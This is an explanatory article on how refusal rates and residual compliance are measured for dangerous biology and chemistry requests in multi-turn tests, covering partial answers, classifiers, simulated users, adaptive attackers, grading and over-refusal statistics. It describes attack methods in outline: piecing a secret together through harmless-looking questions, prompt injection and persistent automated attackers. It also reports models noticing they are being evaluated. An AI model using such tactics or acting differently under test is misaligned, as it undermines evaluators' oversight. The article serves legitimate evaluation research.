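# Measuring refusal and remaining compliance on dangerous biology and chemistry requests in multi-turn conversations

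## What counts as refusing a dangerous biology or chemistry request?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers train them to decline dangerous-capability requests, meaning requests for help that could contribute to making, obtaining or using a chemical or biological weapon. Developers and outside evaluators test how reliably a model declines these requests. They publish the result as a percentage, often in a system card, the document on capabilities and safety that a developer issues with a new model.

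Two common measures are the refusal rate and residual compliance. The refusal rate is the share of requests, or of whole conversations, in which the model declines to help. Residual compliance is the share of dangerous requests or conversations in which the system still gives some of the help sought. Both are hard to interpret until the tester defines what counts as declining.

### Why biology and chemistry get their own tests

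Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies also used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Research on how a virus escapes the immune system helps vaccine designers, but it could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. Specialists call such knowledge dual-use. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) classifies most high-risk biology questions as dual-use. The question may look like ordinary coursework, and the danger depends on how detailed and usable the answer is.

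The purpose of a request is therefore hard to judge from its wording, and even an investigation may not establish it. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that in May 2026 a safety classifier (a separate model that screens requests or replies and can block them) stopped a request to Anthropic's model Claude for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work has legitimate medical uses. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic found a link to a military research institute. Over 30 days, the company identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity and could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts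 to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, argue that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge carries catastrophic risk. Refusing every biology question would therefore block many legitimate ones. Their benchmark, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 542 prompts, which 15 specialists with doctorates wrote and sorted into tiers. The top tier (249 prompts) covers narrow topics with catastrophic potential, and a model should refuse these to general users. A middle tier (149) covers risky techniques that a developer might open to verified researchers. The remaining 144 prompts cover harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary, and a model should answer all of them. For middle-tier prompts, refusing is correct when the user is anonymous but a mistake when the user is a virologist whose credentials the developer has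 checked.

The other reason for separate tests is the size of the possible harm. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model, as a precaution, as one that could significantly help people with basic technical training towards weapons of catastrophic potential. A model that fails on one in a thousand requests for insulting jokes is close to perfect, but the same rate on weapons requests is much harder to call good, since a single failure might help someone cause serious harm.

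### Refusal, compliance and what lies between

A harmless, invented example shows how refusal, full compliance, partial compliance and over-refusal differ. A restaurant tells its chatbot to keep the recipe for the house sauce secret, and a guest asks how to make the sauce. If the chatbot declines, that is a refusal. If it gives the ingredients, quantities and steps, that is full compliance. If it explains that the sauce is an emulsion of butter and vinegar but leaves out the quantities, that is partial compliance, because it supplies some of what the guest asked for and withholds the rest. Another guest asks whether the sauce contains nuts, and the chatbot declines again, which could harm a guest with an allergy. This is over-refusal, which means declining a request that is in fact harmless.

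Real replies need a finer scale, such as the five classes into which *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sorted 13,389 replies from 19 models. Its 141 prompts are requests for help with computational protein design, all framed as legitimate research, so the shares below show how replies spread over the scale, not how often models help with weapons.

| Class of reply | In the sauce example | Share of replies, Weidener and colleagues |
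|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | The whole recipe | 52.8% |
| Partial compliance | The type of sauce, without quantities | 15.8% |
| Indirect refusal | A recipe for a different sauce | 1.1% |
| Direct refusal | An open statement that the chatbot will not help | 29.1% |
| Non-responsive | Text that breaks off or misses the subject | 1.3% |

The refusal rate in Weidener and colleagues' study depends on the definition of refusal, even though the model replies are the same. Their results report strict refusal as direct plus indirect refusals, which comes to 30.2 percent. Their methods instead define the headline figure as direct refusals plus non-responsive replies, which comes to 30.4 percent. Counting every reply short of full compliance gives 47.3 percent.

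The choice matters far more for some models than it does on average. On the riskiest third of the prompts, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B had strict refusal rates of 0.0 and 0.4 percent, so a table of strict refusals alone would show almost no difference between them. But DeepSeek R1 gave partial answers 36.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for Llama.

### The safe partial answer

Partial compliance can be the best reply available or a serious failure. Suppose a guest asks a chatbot for a secret recipe. If the chatbot explains what an emulsion is but withholds the quantities, it protects the recipe and still tells the guest something. A chatbot that gives every quantity and withholds only the garnish has revealed the recipe. Both replies get the same label because each withholds something and supplies the rest.

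The first of these is a safe partial answer, in which the model gives general information but withholds the operational details someone would need to act. Such an answer adds to residual compliance if the tester counts general background as part of the help sought, so a test report should state how the tester treats it.

An omission also does not prove that caution caused it. Nine models in RefusalBench seldom refused but often answered in part, and they produced 540 partial replies on the riskiest prompts. The judging models found a safety-related reason in only 175 of them, or 32.4 percent. The rest may have been incomplete because of missing information or uncertainty.

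OpenAI has trained models to give safe partial answers on purpose. The older method taught a model to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues found it brittle: OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one wording of a question about igniting fireworks material and refused another wording that asked for the same information. Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the output. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts, each reply *i* earns the reward

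*r*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the policy has *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however useful it is. A curt refusal has *s* = 1 but a low *h*. If a safe general answer has *s* = 1 and, say, *h* = 0.6, it beats both, and training pushes the model towards it.

Sorting every reply into refused or complied misclassifies some partial answers. If testers count safe partial answers as compliance, a model looks more dangerous after training that left it no less safe. If they count all partial answers as refusals, they miss replies that give dangerous instructions and omit only minor details. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by grading every reply as safe or unsafe, then scoring the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 (no value, as in a flat refusal) to 4 (a full answer). They ran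 620 biology prompts, including some harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, on two models that differed only in their safety training. The two models had similar safety results, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

Replies graded unsafe also vary widely in how much harm they could do. On those prompts, 14.7 percent of the unsafe replies from OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 percent of those from o3. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, and a language model did the grading, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the training method.

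Anthropic's single-prompt measure, the harmless response rate, is the share of prompts where the reply did not facilitate the requested harm. A safe partial answer therefore counts as harmless, whereas a count of refusals would leave it out. However, Anthropic's reviewers found that Claude Opus 5 explained its reasons for declining more fully than the previous model did, and that it occasionally gave away more operational detail in the process.

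### Where a request can stop

So far the model itself has done the refusing. In a commercial product a request can stop at three places:

- **Before the reply.** A safety classifier reads the incoming message and blocks it. The model writes nothing, and the user sees a fixed notice or an error.
- **In the model's own words.** The model reads the request and declines, wholly or in part, because its training taught it to.
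- **On the way out.** A filter reads what the model has written and can stop the text before the user gets all of it.

In the restaurant example, a crude classifier on incoming messages might block anything that mentions the house sauce, including the question about nuts. A filter on the output would check the reply for quantities, so it could catch a leak even when the question looked innocent. Blocking withholds the text, so only the model itself can give a safe partial answer. A system that relies heavily on blocking will therefore tend to produce outright refusals, even when the model would have given a careful general reply.

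A refusal may thus come from the safeguards around a model and be weak evidence of how the model itself behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released under two names with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A test can also omit safeguards that users would encounter. Anthropic measured the harmlessness of Claude Opus 5 without the live product's real-time detectors, so those percentages don't account for anything the detectors would have stopped.

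Testers also record blocks in different ways. Weidener and colleagues counted a block by a provider's content filter as a direct refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logged classifier blocks separately when screening prompts, reasoning that nothing a user says later in the conversation can change them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) distinguishes blocks at the API, the interface through which software reaches a model, from "soft refusals" by the model itself. Weidener and colleagues use almost the same phrase for a category that covers partial compliance and indirect refusal.

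### What a conversation adds

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* defines a single-turn test as one that assesses one response to one user query. A multi-turn test assesses the model's behaviour over a conversation of several exchanges. Anthropic calls the result the appropriate response rate, which is the share of conversations in which the model behaved acceptably throughout.

What a user said earlier in a conversation can change which reply is right. Under the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model may give a high-level overview of a sensitive subject to a user whose purpose is unclear, but it should refuse the same overview once the user has stated an intent to do harm. Further context sometimes also helps the model recognize harmful intent. In Anthropic's child safety tests, Claude Opus 5 at first took an ambiguous research request as well-meant and answered in too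 much detail, then refused when later turns made the bad intent clearer.

After a refusal, a user may reword the request to seek either the same thing or something less, and the right response depends on which. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The refusal went away in 263 cases. The requests came from public test sets but not from their most harmful category, so they support few conclusions about weapons. Still, a tester cannot treat a refusal followed by an answer as proof that the model gave in, because the user may have asked for an explanation instead of usable material.

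A user can also get dangerous help through a series of questions that each look harmless. Suppose the guest asks which fat goes into the house sauce, how much vinegar a litre of it takes, how warm the butter should be, and when to add the salt. A chatbot that treats each question as ordinary kitchen talk will have given away the recipe by the end, even though the guest never asked for it. Something similar can happen in research. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's cases, in which a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on highly pathogenic bird flu. Claude helped with study planning, data analysis, the interpretation of experiments and writing. These are everyday scientific tasks, so a tester who graded the messages one by one could easily miss what they were for. Anthropic judged that the model gave only limited uplift, meaning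 the increase in what a person can accomplish with a model compared with working without it.

A rate per request is therefore different from a rate per conversation. If a model handled each turn acceptably 98 percent of the time, and turns were independent, it would handle all ten turns acceptably in only about 82 percent of ten-turn conversations. In Anthropic's child safety tests, Claude Opus 5 gave harmless replies to 100 percent of single harmful prompts, but responded appropriately in 86 percent of conversations on the API without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation). The two tests use different prompts and grading rules, so the 14-point gap can't be attributed to length alone.

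Turns also aren't independent in practice. Jordan asked nine models the same final question, sometimes alone and sometimes after the model had refused a larger version of it. The earlier refusal made four of Anthropic's five models more likely to answer, and the largest models from OpenAI and Google less likely to. Jordan asked for opinions about institutions, not about biology, but the results are enough to show that a conversation's result can't be worked out from single-turn scores.

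## How is a multi-turn refusal test built and run?

A multi-turn refusal test requires many conversations with the model, and much of the work is producing the user's messages. In the procedure Anthropic describes in several 2026 system cards, policy experts write a scenario, a language model plays the user, the tested model replies, and a grader scores the finished conversation against a rubric, a written list of what counts as acceptable.

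### Writing a test case

A test case is a written scenario from which a tester can generate many conversations. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, each test case begins with a specification in which experts set the user's goal and tactics and list options for the user's persona, situation, tone and conversation style. The simulated user, a language model that writes the user's messages, picks from these options at random and otherwise follows the specification.

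The restaurant whose chatbot guards the recipe for the house sauce could write a test case like this:

| Part of the test case | Content | Same in every conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Learn the quantities in the house sauce | Yes |
| Tactic | Start with ordinary cooking questions, then offer a new reason after each refusal | Yes |
| Persona | Home cook, catering student or food critic | No |
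| Situation | A dinner party, an exam or a magazine article | No |
| Tone | Friendly or impatient | No |
| Rubric | The chatbot fails if it gives any quantity at any point | Yes |

One conversation might feature an impatient student with an exam tomorrow, and the next a friendly critic writing an article. The options combine in 18 ways (3 × 3 × 2). Ten conversations with randomly picked options would cover about eight of these on average, leaving more than half untested.

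The simulated user also reacts to what the tested model writes, so two conversations from the same test case can go in quite different directions. Anthropic published excerpts from a conversation about fake social media accounts. The simulated user first asked for invented customers to test a customer service chatbot, and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied 15. The user then asked for help turning them into convincing accounts on real platforms. The model refused, and kept refusing as the user reworded the request. In the seventh turn, the user asked how to run a focus group with real participants who know its purpose, and the model helped. The user then returned to the harmful requests for several more turns, and the model refused them all.

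The focus group advice came after several refusals, but it answered a different, legitimate question. Anthropic considered the advice appropriate for its stated purpose but noted that it might add to the risk, given what the user had asked for earlier.

### Running each test case ten times

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on 98 test cases in 10 risk areas, including deadly weapons, cyber harm and influence operations. It ran each test case 10 times, for a total of 980 conversations. Repetition matters because the simulated user picks different characteristics each time and a language model can answer the same message differently.

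With 98 test cases in 10 areas, an average area has about ten scenarios and a hundred conversations. Suppose biology had exactly ten scenarios and the old model passed all of them in every run. A new model that always failed one scenario and always passed the other nine would score ten percentage points lower in biology. Even with a hundred conversations, the result depends heavily on which ten scenarios the experts wrote.

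A few scenarios can lower a model's overall rate, as in the biology results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.5 because it more consistently failed test cases about reverse genetics (studying genes by altering them) and animal models of disease. It often gave helpful information in the early turns, before it recognised signs of a harmful purpose. Anthropic judged this information too general to enable harm directly, and found no statistically significant difference between the two models in any risk area. The explanation is still more useful to a developer than the rate, because it identifies the subjects and the stage of the conversation where the model helped too readily.

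### Choosing what to leave switched on

A tester has to decide which of a product's safeguards and instructions to include. For the Claude Opus 5 card of July 2026, Anthropic left out the safeguards it adds in production, so the rates reflect the model's own behavior.

Anthropic reports each rate separately for the API without a system prompt and for claude.ai, its consumer product, with a nearly final version of its system prompt. A pooled rate would hide differences between the two. For example, according to the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the model responded appropriately in 84 percent of child safety conversations on the API and in 100 percent on claude.ai.

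The two configurations can differ in more than the system prompt. Opus 5 has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before it answers. Its API figures combine conversations with thinking on and off, but thinking is always on in claude.ai, so the thinking mode could account for some of the gap between its two rates. Fable 5.1 always runs with thinking on, so the thinking mode can't explain its 16-point gap.

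Anthropic also names the model that plays the user. It was Claude Opus 4.1 in the published excerpts from the Opus 4.6 tests and Claude Opus 4.6 in the July and September tests. A more persistent simulated user could lower the rate even if the tested model had not changed.

### Reading the published results

Anthropic gives its child safety rates in a table with margins of error, such as 84 percent plus or minus 6, but shows its multi-turn rates for weapons only in a chart. In the July text, Anthropic says that Opus 5's rates on the API, across all the risk areas together, were broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model in the same class.

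The September text reports that, on the API without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on biological weapons, violent extremism, and tracking and surveillance. According to Anthropic, the claude.ai system prompt helped close these gaps, especially in biology, and so did the production safeguards. The text doesn't give the size of the decline in biology, so a reader can't tell whether the model failed a handful of additional conversations or a large share of them.

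In both the February and July cards, Anthropic warns against ranking the risk areas and concluding, for example, that a model is more careful about weapons than about fraud. In February each test case had its own rubric and could differ from the others in difficulty, and in July each risk area had its own rubric. If the restaurant fails the chatbot on the sauce for naming a single quantity, but on the wine list only for reciting the whole list, the chatbot will look more careful about wine because the wine rubric is more lenient.

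Comparing new cards with old ones is also risky, because Anthropic keeps revising the tests. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that it updated its test cases on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. In September it replaced its set on influence operations with 16 new scenarios, each run 10 times. The new set includes requests that look like ordinary work, such as debugging code or editing text, and its grading rules count partial compliance as harmful. A model could therefore score lower on the new set than on the old one without having become more likely to comply with a given harmful request.

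Anthropic deals with this by retesting earlier models and printing their new scores beside the latest model's. An earlier model's score can also change between cards. Claude Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96 percent of child safety conversations on claude.ai in the July card and 98 percent in the September card. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates of the tests, so two models are best compared within one card. Anthropic says the tests are meant to compare models at a given point in time, not to serve as a fixed benchmark.

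The newest results are on a page of summaries dated 2 October 2026, which covers Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026). For biology and chemistry, the summaries describe how much the models could help someone make a weapon and which safeguards Anthropic applies, but they give no multi-turn refusal rate for either subject. The page contains only selections from longer system cards, so the omission is not evidence that Anthropic has stopped running the test. Anthropic was still using simulated users to test for election misuse. Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately in 99 percent of those conversations on the API and 98 percent on claude.ai, up from 93 and 87 percent for Haiku 4.5.

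### How other published tests differ

Several other tests of biology requests score replies to prompts instead of whole conversations.

| Tester | What the tester scores | Size | What counts as a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conversations | 98 test cases in 10 risk areas, 980 conversations | Acceptable behaviour from first turn to last |
| OpenAI (Yuan and colleagues) | Replies | 620 biology prompts | A safe reply that is as helpful as possible |
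| SecureBio (Marshall and colleagues) | Replies | 542 biology prompts | Refusal or an answer, depending on the tier and the user |
| Weidener and colleagues | Replies | 141 prompts on protein design | No single standard; replies fall into five classes |

SecureBio's benchmark has more than five times as many biology prompts as Anthropic had test cases across all its risk areas. A tester can cover many more subjects with single prompts for the same effort, because each needs no simulated user and produces only one reply to grade. Multi-turn conversations can reveal whether a model refuses a direct request and then gives the same help in pieces. Anthropic runs both kinds of test, and its single-turn test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages.

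These differences make it hard to compare developers. Even when every model faces the same test, their safeguards may differ. For example, Anthropic's October page describes a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic and several partners. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers ran Claude without its additional safeguards but reached the other models through public services, which may have included some.

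Here the mismatch can't explain Claude's lead, because any hidden safeguards would have helped its competitors. The same mismatch could change the ranking in a comparison of refusal rates on weapons requests. A model that often complied but was tested with a strict safety classifier might appear to refuse more than a careful model tested without one. A fair comparison would need the same test cases, simulated user and grading rules for every model, and a statement of which safeguards were active.

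### Four ways to produce the user's side

The user's messages in a multi-turn test commonly come from a fixed script, a simulated user, an automated tester that adapts its approach until it succeeds or runs out of attempts, or hired human experts.

| Who produces the messages | Cost | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Low once someone has written it | Poor in long conversations, because the script can't react | Every model gets identical messages |
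| Simulated user | Low per conversation, but experts must write the test cases | Reacts to replies, but may not write like a person | The scenario stays the same while the wording varies |
| Adaptive automated tester | Up to hundreds of messages per task | Resembles a determined attacker with many attempts | Results vary, so each model needs several runs |
| Human experts | Many hours of skilled work per model | Highest, if the experts resemble real attackers | Low, because people learn and change their approach |

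In Jordan's experiments, the fixed script kept the final question the same, so its wording couldn't explain any difference between the models, or between asking the question alone and asking it after a refusal.

The weakness appears when a script runs for many turns. Suppose the restaurant's script has the guest ask for the ingredients in the second message and say in the third, "Thanks, and how long do I whisk them?" If the chatbot refuses to name the ingredients, the third message makes no sense, and the rest of the conversation measures how the chatbot handles a confused guest.

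A simulated user avoids this because it reads each reply before writing the next message, but it can still sound unlike a real person. In the conversation about fake accounts, the simulated user responded to a refusal with "let me recalibrate and clarify the operational parameters". Most people who want fake accounts probably don't write like that, though some do, and the specification may have called for the style.

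If messages are unrealistic, the tested model may notice and behave more carefully than it would with a real user. Anthropic saw models notice a simulation in a different kind of test, where Claude Opus 4.6 invented the results that the tested model received from its software tools. In about 9 percent of these sessions, Claude Opus 4.7 said that it was being evaluated, compared with about 1 percent for three other Claude models. Inconsistencies in the invented results prompted most of these remarks. The test involved tools and time pressure, not dangerous requests in a chat, so the 9 percent figure doesn't apply to refusal tests. But the test shows that some models detect a simulation more readily than others, which could distort a comparison between them.

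Another objection is that Anthropic's evaluations are increasingly automated. The commentator thezvi makes this criticism in *Claude Opus 4.6* and points out that Claude does most of the evaluating in that card. The criticism partly applies to the multi-turn test, in which one Claude model plays the user for another. Models from the same developer may share blind spots, so the simulated user might never try an approach that would work. However, human policy experts write the test cases and read transcripts afterwards to find what the rates don't show. The risk is greatest in whatever the specification leaves to the simulated user.

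A simulated user also makes only one attempt per conversation. It follows its specification, and if the model keeps refusing, the conversation counts as a success for the model. A real attacker could start again with a different approach. Adaptive automated testers imitate this persistence, and Anthropic uses one in cybersecurity. The Opus 5 card describes a version in which the attacker is a language model without safeguards. It may send up to 400 messages, it learns when the system has blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point to try something else. The test measures the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the forbidden help.

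Such a tester can expose weaknesses that a single polite conversation would miss. Anthropic found that an attacker of this kind succeeded on most tasks against Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and on 5 percent against Claude Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. Results vary from run to run, so in September Anthropic standardised on eight runs per model to narrow the margins of error. It also removed two tasks and added seven, and reran the test for four models because scores from the old set would no longer have been comparable.

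This method is harder to use in biology and chemistry. In the cybersecurity test, a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal inside a sealed-off computer. Testers can't safely check weapons instructions by following them, so a grader has to judge from the text alone whether a reply gives real help. An adaptive attacker that makes hundreds of attempts will find the grader's recurring mistakes. A high attack success rate could then mean that the attacker had found ways to get replies that only look dangerous.

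Human experts can recognise when an answer would really help and can invent approaches that aren't in any specification, but they are slow. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safeguards, spent about 100 hours on the cybersecurity safeguards of Opus 5 and completed one of the assigned tasks. It spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1, sending more than 6,500 requests, and obtained no working attack from that model alone. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 16 hours on Opus 5 and completed none of its tasks.

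Results like these are difficult to turn into a rate. The testers spent different amounts of time on each model, and perhaps had better luck with some than others. It is also debatable what counts as a success. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaches of Fable 5.1's safeguards, but when Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that one involved only work that its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had obtained material that the policy also permits when someone asks for it by itself. A claim that experts found no way through means little unless readers know how many hours the experts spent and what they were trying to get.

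An organiser can make human testing more consistent by giving many people the same tasks under the same rules. Gray Swan did this in a one-week competition on prompt injection, with prizes for successful attacks. It hid each model's identity and accepted at most one successful attack per person for each setting and model. Over more than 15,000 attempts, 0.4 percent succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. This is a proper rate, but it depends on who entered and how hard they tried.

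Testers can also turn attacks found by people into a fixed script. For the prompt injection benchmark on which Anthropic compared Opus 5 with other developers' models, people first looked for attacks in 28 scenarios. The testers then removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. They can rerun these attacks on every new model with little extra work. But the set becomes dated, because people found the attacks by probing earlier models. A new model may resist all of them and still have a weakness that nobody has looked for.

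## How is a conversation graded, and how far can the grade be trusted?

Before a test conversation can count towards a percentage, a grader, which may be a person or a model, must decide whether the tested model behaved acceptably. The tester must define refusal for the grader and choose whether to count replies, conversations or whole scenarios. These choices can greatly change the percentage even if the grader never makes a mistake. Graders do make mistakes, and when real failures are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them.

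### One set of replies, several rates

The refusal rate for the replies that Weidener and colleagues collected is 30.2 percent under the strict definition and 47.3 percent under the lenient one, which counts every reply short of full compliance as a refusal. Adding only the non-responsive replies to the strict rate gives 31.5 percent, so nearly all of the difference comes from partial compliance. The most important grading decision is therefore whether to count partial answers as refusals. If these had been dangerous requests, residual compliance would have been 52.8 percent counting only full answers and 68.6 percent counting partial answers too.

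The definition of refusal also affects comparisons between harmless and risky subjects. Counting softer forms of refusal, mainly partial compliance, added 18.0 points to the refusal rate on harmless prompts but only 13.5 points on the riskiest ones. Switching from the strict to the lenient definition would therefore reduce the difference between the two kinds of prompt for the same replies.

Whether refusals are counted by conversation or by topic can matter even more. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 38 contested topics, such as euthanasia and the death penalty. A simulated user discussed each topic with each model in three separate conversations, once as an undecided person, once as a supporter and once as an opponent. When asked directly for its opinion, Llama 4 Maverick refused to engage in 34 of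 114 conversations (29.8 percent), but it refused in all three conversations on only 3 of 38 topics (7.9 percent).

Both figures are correct. The three topics account for nine of the refusals, and the other 25 came on topics where the model answered at least one of the users. A tester could also count every topic on which the model refused at least one user. That would give at least 42 percent, because those 25 refusals, with no more than two per topic, must cover at least 13 more topics.

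The same choice arises in tests of dangerous requests. Suppose a tester runs ten biology scenarios ten times each, and the model gives dangerous help once in each of five scenarios. The model has failed in 5 percent of conversations and at least once in 50 percent of scenarios, but it has not failed most of the time in any scenario. The 5 percent figure describes what happens on a single attempt, while the 50 percent figure is closer to what a persistent user would find.

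A majority rule can hide such failures completely. Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt to each model five times and recorded the most common label as the overall classification for that pair. A model that refused three times and complied twice would count as refusing. That label is a reasonable summary of the model's typical behaviour, but a poor one if the two compliant answers could do serious harm.

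### Searching for phrases

The cheapest grader is a program that searches replies for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same reply the same grade. But it grades a reply by its wording, which can be a poor guide to the information the reply reveals.

Jordan compared the two approaches on 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, from ten public test sets. Each model answered every prompt once. A program checked whether the reply opened with a refusal phrase, and two language models from other developers judged whether the reply was a refusal.

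| Model | Refusal rate by opening phrase | Refusal rate by grading models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.0% | 11.5% |

The program counted too many refusals for GPT-5 mini, which often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered the question. It counted too few for Opus 5, which tended to decline in a conversational way, without a stock phrase at the start. Based on opening phrases, GPT-5 mini seems to refuse almost five times as often as Opus 5, but according to the grading models it refuses less than twice as often.

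Phrase matching did much better in Weidener and colleagues' check, where it agreed with a panel of grading models on 97.3 percent of 150 prompts. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the program missed. Their program searched the first 600 characters instead of just the opening words, which may explain part of the difference, but they also used different models and prompts. A tester can't assume that a phrase matcher that works on one set of models will work on another.

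For dangerous requests, counting help as a refusal is the more serious error. If the restaurant's chatbot replies "I'm sorry, I can't share our recipes, but most cooks would use 200 grams of butter", a phrase matcher may record a refusal even though the reply gave the guest a quantity.

### Separating the model from the classifier

Even a grader that reads every reply correctly misses the requests that a safety classifier stopped. Jordan used the technical data that providers return with each reply, such as error codes and stop reasons, to separate these blocks from refusals that the model wrote itself. Of the 7,664 prompts given to Opus 5, the classifier stopped 794 and the model refused 790, so the classifier accounted for 50.1 percent of all refusals. The test sets label 517 of the 794 blocked prompts as harmless.

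The classifier's share of over-refusals was even larger on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that look dangerous. The classifier blocked 17.4 percent of the prompts and the model declined another 6.2 percent, so the classifier accounted for 73.7 percent of Opus 5's over-refusals on this set. Retraining the model to be less cautious could remove only the rest.

Other models had far fewer blocks. Jordan counted 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 and 19 for two Gemini models, and none for GPT-5 mini. The comparison between Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini therefore depends on whether blocks are counted as refusals. The 11.5 percent in the table appears to be Opus 5's written refusals as a share of the prompts that got past the classifier. As a share of all prompts, they are 10.3 percent, about half of GPT-5 mini's rate. Including blocks raises Opus 5's figure to 20.7 percent, practically level with GPT-5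 mini's. Someone choosing a product would want blocks included, because a user gets no answer whether the prompt is blocked or refused, but someone studying the model's own judgement would want them left out.

Blocks can also account for an apparently perfect score. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 additional prompts that any well-trained model should refuse and sent each one five times. Four Claude models each refused all 75 times. All of these refusals were blocks by a content filter, so the result shows that the filter worked, but not what the models would have written without it.

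### Why the grader needs the whole conversation

A grader can score each reply separately or read the conversation as a whole. Scoring replies separately is simpler and shows at which turn something went wrong, but it can miss help that builds up over several turns, as when the restaurant's guest pieces the recipe together from small questions. If the rubric fails only replies that give away more than half of the recipe, the chatbot will pass every turn.

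A grader can weigh what Anthropic called the "cumulative information risk" only by reading the turns together. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, a grader who saw only the turn with the focus-group advice would find an honest question and a suitable answer, and would not know that the user had just been asking for help with fake accounts.

Grading turns separately can also make a model look too cautious. In another conversation from the same tests, the user asked in the fifth turn which software and communities professionals use for a certain kind of design work. Opus 4.6 declined, pointing out that the user had begun by asking it to convert a file for a 3D-printed firearm and had since been approaching the same goal from different angles. A grader who saw only the fifth turn could easily mistake this response for over-refusal.

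Some multi-turn studies deliberately show the grader only part of the conversation. Jordan's grading models saw only the final request and the reply to it. This suited his study of whether an earlier refusal changes the answer to an identical request, because a grader that knew about the refusal might have judged the answer differently. The same design would be a poor way to measure how much dangerous help a user collects over the whole conversation.

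Nogueira and colleagues normally graded only the model's last reply, although the grader could read the whole conversation. When they graded all five turns in a sample of 289 conversations, the verdict stayed the same in only 31.5 percent. They were testing opinions, and a late change of position may be what the tester wants to capture. In a weapons test, grading only the last reply would be a mistake, because a model that gave dangerous details in the third turn and refused in the fifth would pass.

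A grader that reads the whole conversation must decide how to treat help that seemed reasonable when the model gave it, such as the early answers that made Opus 4.6 fail some biology test cases. Failing the model for such answers arguably penalizes it for something it couldn't have predicted, but the user keeps the information whether or not the model was at fault. A rubric should therefore state whether it judges the model's conduct at each point or what the user has obtained by the end, because the two standards can give the same conversation different grades.

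### How often graders agree

Language models do much of the grading, because people can't read thousands of long conversations for every new release. A common safeguard is to compare the answers of several grading models. Weidener and colleagues used three, from NVIDIA, Cohere and AI21, and avoided using any company's model to grade its own products. They used the most common label, or the most restrictive one if all three graders chose different labels.

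The three graders each chose a different label for 257 of 12,684 replies, or 2.0 percent. Weidener and colleagues argue that this leaves the refusal rate unaffected, because the final label was some form of refusal or non-response in 256 of the 257 cases. But their tie rule almost guarantees that outcome. Only two of the five labels, full and partial compliance, involve helping, so three different labels must include at least one of the others, and the rule assigns the most restrictive. If one grader chose full compliance, another partial compliance and the third refusal, the reply would count as a refusal. A 2 percent disagreement hardly matters across these models, whose refusal rates ran from under 1 percent to almost 95 percent, but it would matter a great deal in a test where the true rate of dangerous help was 1 percent.

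When the graders disagreed, Jordan did not count the reply as compliance. This rule is cautious when the claim is that a technique makes models comply more often, but it can make a safety test miss replies that only one grader considers dangerous help. A tester who mainly wants to avoid missing failures could count a reply if either grader flags it, and accept more false alarms.

How well graders agree depends on the material. In Jordan's main experiment, which asked for opinions about institutions, the two graders agreed on whether the model had complied in 96.8 to 99.7 percent of conversations, depending on the model tested. For the public test-set requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, agreement was 85.0 to 94.1 percent. Nogueira and colleagues had four models grade the same 300 conversations, and all four agreed on 70.3 percent of them. Rewriting the instructions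 for one of these graders changed 8 percent of its verdicts.

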